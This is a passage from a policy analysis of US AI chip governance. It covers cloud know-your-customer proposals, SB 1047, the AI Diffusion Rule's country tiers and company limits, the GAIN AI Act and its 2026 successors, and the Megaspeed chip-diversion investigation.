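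For AI, however, a rule about large training runs can exempt small providers without becoming less effective, since a provider with 500 chips can't host such a run. The exemption should depend on how much computing power a provider can offer to one customer rather than on its revenue or number of employees, because a neocloud with a small staff may control tens of thousands of chips.

Some commenters also expected customers to move to foreign providers. Customers who rent only a few servers can do this easily, and many would, to avoid handing over their details. A developer who needs 60,000 advanced chips has far fewer providers to choose from, especially while capacity is scarce. To keep customers from leaving in the long run, Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the one that coordinates rules against money laundering, and suggest that the United States could sell its best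 chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. They admit that this restriction could damage the American chip industry, and it would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

All three objections are much stronger against checks on every foreign customer than against checks on the largest ones. Commerce combined the two kinds of check, which exposed a fairly modest proposal about AI training to the opposition that a general identity rule for the internet was bound to attract.

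### California's attempt to cover domestic customers

The emergency powers behind both orders apply to dealings with foreigners. Order 14110 separately required American developers to report their own large training runs, and owners of very large clusters to report their locations. It gave cloud companies no role in checking the developers' reports. Heim and colleagues thought regular checks on domestic customers would probably need new legislation.

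California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024. SB 1047 was mainly about the developers of large models, but it also put duties on anyone who operated a computing cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their peak 8-bit speed. Order 14110 had used the same threshold. The duties applied when a customer rented enough computing power to train a model that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million.

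| | Commerce's draft rule | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | American cloud companies of any size | Operators of very large clusters |
| Which customers they check | Foreign customers of any size | Any customer renting enough to train a very large model |
| What they ask about purpose | Whether a foreign customer may train a large model | The customer's business purpose, and whether it intends to train such a model |
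| How long they keep records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years |
| What the government receives | Annual certificates and reports of training runs | Records, if the state's attorney general asks |
| Power to stop a customer | Only if Commerce restricts a foreign person or country | The operator must be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly |

SB 1047 was closer to Egan and Heim's proposal than the Commerce draft was. It would not have applied to ordinary customers, but it would have covered OpenAI and Anthropic when they rented clusters. Its reporting rules were weaker, since the attorney general would have had to know which operator to ask. It also measured each cluster separately, so a customer could have avoided any check by training the same model for longer on a cluster of 40,000 H100s.

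Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to rules that depended on a model's size and cost. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and places duties on developers but not on cluster operators. Since November 2026, the federal government has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This gives chip owners a strong reason to find out whether a customer is Chinese, but no reason to ask what an American customer is training.

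## The AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing built around a few large buyers

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set out who could own AI chips outside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no one ever had to comply with its main provisions. They still show in detail how a government might control chips by trusting a small number of large owners.

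### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions for some buyers. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries into three groups. How an export was treated depended on both where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten EU members (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). A company from the top group could import unlimited chips into any of them once it had signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from outside the group for training the most advanced models. The bottom group consisted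 of Macau and about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would normally refuse licences for these.

About 150 countries were in the middle group, among them Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Saudi Arabia. Buyers there had three ways to get chips:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million a year without a licence. An H100 scores 15,831, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculate in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, so this allowed about 1,700 H100s.
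- **Licences within a national limit.** BIS would normally approve larger orders until the country had received chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. After that it would refuse. The limit could double if the country's government aligned its export controls with those of the United States.
- **Authorisation.** A data centre company that met strict security standards could import chips without a licence for each order, and its chips did not count towards the national limit.

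Fifty thousand H100s would draw about 72 megawatts, while Patel and colleagues counted roughly 3,000 megawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone. Because the limit stayed fixed as chips improved, it allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. One cloud company could have used up a country's three-year limit with a single cluster costing around $1 billion.

### What BIS offered to approved companies

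A company with its headquarters in the top group could apply for a universal authorisation, which would let it build data centres anywhere outside the bottom group. BIS aimed to decide within 30 days. In return, the company had to accept limits on where it put its chips:

- no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top group
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the top group
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

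These percentages applied to all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so Google's TPUs would have counted along with the chips it bought from Nvidia.

A national authorisation was also open to companies from the middle group, but covered only one country at a time. Its limit was a number of chips rather than a percentage, and rose from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS could ask for an agreement with the country's government first. Unlike the holder of a universal authorisation, the company also had to give BIS a list of its customers.

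Both authorisations required companies to meet the security standards for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, with an outside audit every year. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either roving guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company could not depend on advanced chips from China. It could not train the most advanced models outside the top group, or rent out chips to companies from outside that group to train such models, though it could let foreign customers run finished models. It had to report its chips to BIS twice a year, and BIS could withdraw the authorisation if the company broke the rules.

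If all five hyperscalers had applied, these reports would have covered about 71% of the world's AI computing power. But a company that built only in the top group did not need to apply, so coverage depended on how much large owners wanted to expand elsewhere.

### One million H100-equivalents under the rule

Suppose an American hyperscaler with a universal authorisation owned one million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to use its full allowance there. If it did, at most 250,000 would be left for the 18 allies.

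| | American hyperscaler with universal authorisation | Local cloud company with national authorisation | Local cloud company without authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in one middle-group country | 70,000 | 100,000 at the end of 2025, 320,000 in 2027 | About 50,000 through 2027, shared with all other unauthorised buyers |
| Limit across the middle group | 250,000 | A separate allowance in each country that BIS approves | Whatever remains of each country's limit |
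| Effect of tripling its total holdings | Limit in one country rises to 210,000 | None | None |
| Licence needed for large orders | No | No | Yes |

The hyperscaler could therefore have put more chips in the country than all the unauthorised companies there combined. Its limit would also have grown with its business, while theirs stayed fixed. Seven per cent of what the five American hyperscalers together owned at the end of 2025 is almost one million H100-equivalents, or twenty times the national limit.

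The percentage limit left smaller companies with much less room in each country. For an authorised company, 7% of its holdings exceeded the national limit only if it had more than about 713,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, with about 852,000 at the end of 2025, would have been above that level, and xAI would have been below it. A cloud company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 in any one country.

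The table also shows that a local company could get the largest allowance in a single country. By 2027, a hyperscaler would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to match the allowance of a local company with a national authorisation, and at the end of 2025 only Google had that many. But BIS had more discretion over national authorisations, so a local company could not be as sure of getting one.

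### Who gained and who lost

Patel and colleagues did not expect the 25% and 50% limits to affect Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta for several years, because these companies already had so much of their computing power in the United States. In middle-group countries, they would have competed against local firms that had to share a fixed number of chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points out that a country that reached its limit could still get more computing power by bringing in an approved cloud company. The rule therefore restricted chip purchases by a country's own companies much more than it restricted the computing power available to its people.

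Oracle was the exception among the hyperscalers. Patel and colleagues found that its plans for Malaysia far exceeded the 7% limit, while Microsoft's came right up to it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in TipRanks' *Oracle Stock (ORCL) Slips as It Warns of Billion Dollar Blow*, Oracle was worried about a planned $6.5 billion investment there, which was more than half of its 2024 spending on buildings and equipment. A company with several times Oracle's computing power could have built the same data centres and stayed within the limit.

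The rule's effect on each country depended on the earlier controls. Buyers in Malaysia and Singapore had been able to import advanced chips without a licence and would now have faced a limit. Buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed a licence for any quantity, so the exception for small orders would have made those orders easier. The Emirati technology company G42 could also have applied for a national authorisation, the terms of which included verifiable security commitments and an assurance that the company would not use the chips for purposes such as mass surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

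Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could have kept renting chips outside China to run their models. Patel and colleagues think the US government deliberately allowed this, because a Chinese company that depends on American cloud companies is easy to cut off later.

### The case for the rule

The Biden administration wanted to spread American AI technology while keeping it out of China and keeping the most important data centres in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that approved companies could expand quickly while the training of the most advanced models stayed "at home". It adds that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no licence. The limits also gave the United States something to bargain with. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration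 May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists bargaining with other governments as one of the rule's three aims, alongside controlling the technology and promoting American products.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives a reason for limiting even trusted companies. Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, permits are easy to get and governments offer incentives. Those places are not always reliable partners of the United States, and every new site gives someone another opportunity to divert chips. This is a good argument for some limit on where companies build, since no single company has a reason to consider how much of the world's computing power ends up in a given country, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 7% of each company's total. A percentage keeps a company from depending too heavily on one country, but it doesn't limit how much all the approved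 companies together may install there.

### Objections from Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and complained that the government had drafted it in secret, without proper review by Congress. It also objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. That objection was weak, because exporters didn't need an individual licence to send chips to countries outside the bottom group if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's charge that the government was trying to "rig market outcomes" had more substance, because the rule favoured the customers whose dominance Nvidia had been trying to reduce by supporting smaller cloud companies.

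Oracle began campaigning against the rule before it came out. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024), its executive vice-president Ken Glueck warned that the plan would hand most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he called it one of the most destructive regulations the American technology industry had ever faced. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes his prediction that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. That figure is hard to believe, because Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centres, found that most existing and planned AI capacity was in the top group, where companies from that group faced no limit on the number of chips.

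Microsoft's criticism was more selective. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described visiting Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres. Poland was in the middle group and could not be sure of getting chips. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy* reports that Microsoft wanted the government to drop the limits on countries in that group but keep the security requirements. This would have removed the limits that restricted Microsoft while keeping the requirements that small competitors would have found hardest to meet.

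Smith also warned that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries they could not rely on the United States, as Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) reported. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that countries in the middle group would build up supplies of chips from outside the United States. Patel and colleagues rejected the idea that China could use the rule to gain influence abroad. Whether it could depended largely on how many good chips it could spare for export, and on whether renting from an approved American company would satisfy the countries concerned.

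### Objections from governments in the middle group

The rule divided the European Union, leaving 17 of its 27 members in the middle group. Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania said in a joint statement published by Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that this division risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and would harm their AI industries. Poland and Israel also felt wronged, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.

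Baltic companies would have been at a disadvantage even if their countries had never needed 50,000 H100s each by 2027. Only companies headquartered in the top group of countries had unlimited access. A Lithuanian cloud company that wanted to build a large data centre in Germany would have needed a national authorisation, whereas a German competitor could have bought the chips without one.

*Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, said it was unclear how the United States had arrived at the limits for countries and companies. This was a practical problem as well as a political one, because BIS set no limits for the years after 2027 and a data centre takes years to plan and build.

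### How the rule ended

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No general replacement followed for a year and a half, and the old text remained in the regulations. Some parts restated earlier guidance, so exporters could not be sure which provisions still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

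BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its new rule on remote access. It kept an exception for private companies that make AI chips or store them before delivery. It also kept a provision that applies US export law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped. This provision matters for any future rule on buyers because it covers chips sent directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia.

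The November rule brings back one form of preferential treatment in a simpler version. It requires licences for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale.

### Whether the rule would have strengthened the largest companies

Brookings called the few approved companies a "cartel" and predicted that they would use their close relationship with the government to press for interpretations of the rule that protected their position. New companies would struggle to get approval however good their products were. The shortage of chips would also raise prices in the middle group, benefiting the companies that could still import them.

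Patel and colleagues went further, calling the rule "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". If they mean that these companies shaped the rule to suit themselves, there is little public evidence of this in Microsoft's case. Fortune (2025) cites a newspaper report that Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia lobbied against the rule before it came out, and six weeks after it came out Microsoft publicly asked the new administration to change it. Microsoft may still have stood to benefit from the rule despite opposing it.

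The rule's text supports the weaker claim that it would have favoured large companies. The percentage limits gave larger companies larger allowances, and part of the cost of meeting the security standards doesn't depend on a company's size. If that part came to $50 million, it would add $50 per H100-equivalent for a company with a million of them and $5,000 for a company with 10,000.

But this advantage would have been limited to the middle group. CoreWeave and Nebius could have bought as many chips as they could afford for data centres in the United States and Western Europe, where most of the market was. Patel and colleagues expected the largest neoclouds to be unaffected. Local cloud companies in countries such as Malaysia had the most to lose, and they would have depended on how readily BIS granted national authorisations.

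Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data centre revenue fell from 69% to 56% in the year to October 2026, which shows that smaller buyers could grow quickly when the rule was not in force. This doesn't settle whether the rule would have held them back, because many of them may have installed their chips in the United States, where it would not have limited them. Testing the claim would require knowing who owned the new chips in each middle-group country, which Nvidia's accounts don't show.

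The rule's effect on smuggling is just as uncertain. Thirty front companies, each buying just under 1,700 H100s, could have acquired more chips in one year than the national limit allowed in three, without a licence. The rule counted orders by companies with the same ultimate parent together, so the smugglers would have had to hide that the companies had the same owner. Patel and colleagues noted that the Chinese company Huawei had already used a complex network of shell companies to buy other controlled technology, and doubted that the US government could prevent the same with AI chips. The limits on hyperscalers would not have stopped these purchases, because the front companies would have been small buyers.

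The best evidence about the rule is the opposition to it, because no one ever had to comply. The rule depended on large cloud companies accepting inspections and reports in exchange for easier exports, but it also limited their growth in the countries where they wanted to expand. Microsoft and Oracle evidently cared more about the limits than about any advantage over local rivals. Their opposition was not the only reason the limits were removed, since a change of president gave them the chance to have this done.

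A government that wanted such a bargain without favouring the largest owners could give every approved company the same allowance, as the national authorisations did. That would treat a neocloud and a hyperscaler equally in each country, but it would also make the hyperscalers, whose reports would have covered most of the world's chips, less willing to take part.

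## The GAIN AI Act: a proposal to serve American buyers first

Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the GAIN AI Act had the support of some large cloud companies. Its main provision would have required sellers such as Nvidia to certify, before exporting advanced AI chips to China or about two dozen other countries, that they had offered them to American buyers first. The Senate passed the proposal on 9 October 2025 as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2026. Congress dropped it that December, but parts of it returned in 2026.

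### What a seller would have had to certify

In November 2025 the sponsors, led by the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, also introduced the proposal as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It required a licence to export data centre AI chips to any company located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or whose ultimate parent company had its headquarters there. An applicant had to certify that:

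- it had announced the planned sale publicly, given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips, and given preference to anyone who then took material steps to buy them within another 15 business days
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that used similar production processes or supplies
- it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing production capacity for American buyers, in the following 12 months
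- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

Without this certificate, BIS had to refuse the licence. An earlier amendment in the Congressional Record (2025) required the certificate for exports to the listed countries. The November bill also covered exports to a Chinese company's data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

The backlog test was the hardest to meet, because a single unfilled American order could have blocked every sale of comparable chips to China. An order counted if it specified a quantity, price and delivery time and the seller could not fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. With Nvidia short of supply, the test would have worked much like a ban, although Nvidia could have argued that a long wait is standard in a shortage. Once supply caught up with demand, the test would no longer have blocked sales, however useful the chips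 were to China's armed forces, though BIS could still have refused a licence on other grounds.

### Who counts as an American buyer

The bill did not define "United States person", but it amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which defines the term to include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States. A university, a start-up, Microsoft and the American subsidiary of a German company would therefore all have had the same right to buy first.

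A cloud company's Irish subsidiary would not have qualified, but its American parent could have placed the order. The bill did not require the chips to stay in the United States, so the parent could have claimed chips meant for a Chinese buyer and installed them in Dublin.

Another clause would have let a "trusted United States person" send chips to data centres in any foreign country that was not a country of concern, without the usual licence, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company needed strong security and an annual audit or attestation. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company, and it could not put a majority of its computing power abroad. An American hyperscaler with one million H100-equivalents could therefore have put 500,000 of them in Saudi Arabia, compared with 70,000 under the Diffusion Rule.

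The certificate did not apply to chips designed and made "exclusively for internal use". This would have exempted Google's TPUs when Google was their only user. Now that Google sells some of them, the word "exclusively" could cause a dispute, though only if Google wanted to send TPUs to a country of concern.

### Dividing 100 chips among 130 orders

The bill put American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers but set no order among the American buyers. It expressly gave officials no power to choose among them, which left the choice to the seller.

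Suppose a chip designer can supply 100 units and has orders for 130. Hyperscalers have ordered 70, American start-ups 30, American universities 10, European companies 10 and Chinese companies 10. American orders alone total 110, so some American buyers will have to wait, and the backlog test rules out any sale to China.

| Rule | Hyperscalers | Start-ups | Universities | European buyers | Chinese buyers |
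|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priority, everyone gets the same fraction of their order | 53.8 | 23.1 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| No priority, seller serves hyperscalers first | 70 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GAIN AI Act, same fraction for everyone else | 58.3 | 25 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 0 |
| GAIN AI Act, seller serves hyperscalers first | 70 | 18 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| GAIN AI Act, seller fills the smallest orders first | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
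| All Americans before all foreigners, same fraction for each American | 63.6 | 27.3 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 |

If the seller keeps dividing chips the same way, the Act gives start-ups two or three more units. Changing how the seller divides them makes a difference of up to 12 units. European buyers also gain slightly, because the Act affects only sales to countries of concern. They lose everything only under a broader rule that puts Americans ahead of all foreigners.

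Filling the same fraction of every order rewards buyers who order more than they need. If the hyperscalers doubled their order to 140, they would receive 73.7 units under the Act and start-ups would receive 15.8. The bill required BIS to set conditions for ignoring first-refusal requests not made in good faith, but had no equivalent provision for inflated orders in the backlog.

Nvidia might not favour its largest customers, since it has its own reasons to support smaller clouds. Universities are in a weaker position, because thirty business days is very little time to find money for a cluster and many academic groups rent computing power instead of buying chips. To help them, a government would have to reserve part of the supply for small buyers or pay for their access.

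### Who supported it and who fought it

Microsoft backed the bill publicly. The evidence for Amazon's support is less direct. Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon had joined Microsoft and that Anthropic was also in favour. BusinessWorld's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* reports that officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told the Senate they supported the bill. Google and Meta had taken no position.

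The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) argued that chips sold to China come at the expense of American buyers. Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* quotes the group's example that in late 2024 customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. The argument was strongest for the B30A, a Blackwell chip Nvidia was developing for China, because it would probably have needed some of the same production capacity as the chips Americans were waiting for.

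Nvidia denied that it deprived American customers. It warned that the bill would restrict competition "in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips", according to Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports*. The article puts Nvidia's spending on lobbying against the bill at $3.5 million, while Senator Banks later said it was $5 million. American lobbying disclosures don't divide spending by bill, so either figure may include lobbying on other issues.

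The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), to which Nvidia belongs, argued that American buyers would get enough chips without the Act and that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers if American supply seemed unreliable. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule. That comparison goes too far, because the GAIN AI Act left buyers in the Diffusion Rule's middle group of countries free to order chips. The association's concern about reliability is more reasonable, since a customer in India might fear that Congress would later extend American buyers' priority to all exports.

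The White House also objected. David Sacks, its AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration thought it would hinder the spread of American chips abroad and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that some officials also doubted a new law was necessary, because the Commerce Department could already control these exports.

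### From the 2025 defence bill to the 2026 one

The House's defence bill had no equivalent provision, as Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* notes, so the two chambers had to negotiate. They left the Act out of the final bill in December 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this to Nvidia's lobbying with White House backing. It is hard to tell whether the lobbying or the White House's backing mattered more, since opposition from the president's staff alone might have persuaded Republican negotiators.

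Purchase priority returned within weeks as a regulation. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Among other conditions, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that there is sufficient supply in the United States. The exporter must also state how many units it has shipped there and certify that the sale will not delay existing or new orders, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. The officials who thought the Commerce Department could do this without a new law were right, but the department can also remove the supply condition without asking Congress.

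Congress turned to stricter limits. As the administration moved to approve H200 sales, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give lawmakers 30 days to review chip sales to adversaries. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) describes the first draft. In April, GAIN AI Act sponsors Banks, Warren and Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026).

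Mast's version for the House defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require BIS, rather than the seller, to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce Americans' access to AI chips or to components such as high-bandwidth memory. American buyers would have no right to claim the chips, so a hyperscaler could no longer block a sale just by placing an order. BIS would also have to refuse every licence for chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more, which includes Blackwell chips but not the H100. Americans would not need priority over Chinese buyers for chips above that limit, because nobody could sell them to China.

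Mast's version keeps the exemption for trusted American companies and adds "robust know-your-customer standards" and security requirements for remote access. The GAIN AI Act would have let these companies install chips abroad without requiring them to check who rented the chips.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 8 December 2026. It contains three chip measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026):

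- **The AI Overwatch Act.** Faisal reports that the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would last at least 18 months. Mast's June version had no end date, so negotiators have changed at least this part. The Act would also cover Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries.
- **The Chip Security Act.** BIS would require a way to check where exported chips are. The options include inspections, statements from companies and signals sent by the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia staff told him they could do it.
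- **The MATCH Act.** It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were still lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the chip provisions. Opinion in Congress then moved against the companies. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) cites lawmakers and advocates who thought the measures more likely to pass after news that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that the bill still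 needed final votes in both chambers as of 9 December, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass it within days.

### Allies of export control, or customers who wanted more chips

Microsoft and Amazon may have backed the GAIN AI Act to keep advanced chips from China, to get more chips for themselves, or both. The extra chips would have been useful but not transformative. Customers headquartered in China provided about 9% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026. If all of that revenue had come from AI chips, and Nvidia had divided those chips among its other customers in proportion to their purchases, each would have received about 10% more. The real figure would have been lower, because Nvidia also sells products that the Act did not cover.

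The exemption for foreign data centres was probably worth more to the Act's corporate backers. They favoured this clause because it would have made their global operations easier, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The exemption closely matched Microsoft's request earlier in 2025 to drop the Diffusion Rule's limits on countries and keep its security requirements. Meta's silence also fits this explanation. Meta bought more from Nvidia than Amazon did, so it had at least as much to gain from extra supply, but it had no cloud business to expand abroad. However, Google was also silent, even though it did have such a business.

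The cloud companies' concern about China may still have been sincere. The Act is a poor test of that because it required little of them. They would have had to meet security standards only if they wanted the exemption, while Nvidia would have had to publish notices, track backlogs and give up sales. The cloud companies' response to a duty to identify their tenants, or to turn away Chinese ones, would be better evidence of how sincere they were.

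Cloud companies' interest in stopping chip sales to China also depends on the shortage. While chips are scarce, every chip that a Chinese company can't buy is one that an American cloud company might get, but that benefit disappears if chips become plentiful. A Chinese company that can't buy chips may also want to rent them, which makes it a potential customer for the same cloud companies. A government can therefore expect these companies to help pass rules for Nvidia, but to put up much more resistance to rules that cover their own customers.

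## Megaspeed: a small cloud company accused of diverting chips

A duty on the five American hyperscalers would miss buyers like Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and 2025. American investigators suspect that it diverted chips to China, and the US government added it to a trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed describes its work as "legitimate and lawful business", and no authority had found that it violated export controls by 25 November, when AsiaOne published *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

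### Origins, purchases and money

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, which Bloomberg calls a spin-off of a Chinese gaming company. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, the businesswoman who controlled it. That November a new Singapore company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner, and Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner for the Asia-Pacific region.

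Megaspeed's assets then rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to the business filings in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion in Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). Bloomberg later called the company the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.

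If each H100 and its share of the server cost $35,000, then $4.6 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s. Those chips would provide less than 1% of the world's AI computing power, and Microsoft alone paid Nvidia about nine times that sum in 2025. But 130,000 chips is more than twice the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' example of a large training run.

Much of the hardware appears to have gone to Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024. Some of the money came from Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. An unnamed source told Reuters that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-East Asia. In return, Apex received a claim on some of their assets. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link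 traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that corporate records show the agreement with SpeedMatrix, dated June 2024. The agreement covers specified computer and network equipment and was still in force in November 2026.

Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleges that Alibaba used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it stood to profit if investors believed the allegation. Advance payments are also common in this business, and CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of them in one quarter. But if most of Apex's $4.2 billion went to Megaspeed, one Chinese customer may have paid for most of Megaspeed's hardware.

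### Inquiries in three countries

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a short account of the American investigation on 16 November. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as chief executive. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The departments did not say how many chips the agents expected to find or how many they found.

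The case drew much more attention in autumn 2026, when reports named Alice Huang as the suspected Chinese agent who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned in November, though Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) describes his job loss as temporary. The affair helps explain politicians' sudden interest in Megaspeed, but it is not evidence about where the chips went.

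Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). They are suspected of making false declarations when buying servers and of related breaches of Singaporean law. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Police found no offence by Alice Huang but warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Police are still investigating the company and six people linked to it.

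Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that SpeedMatrix was not under investigation. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, and denied that it had ever cleared SpeedMatrix or its parent. The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of Malaysia. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips only since July 2025 (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by then, so most of Megaspeed's chips probably arrived when no permit was needed to export them again.

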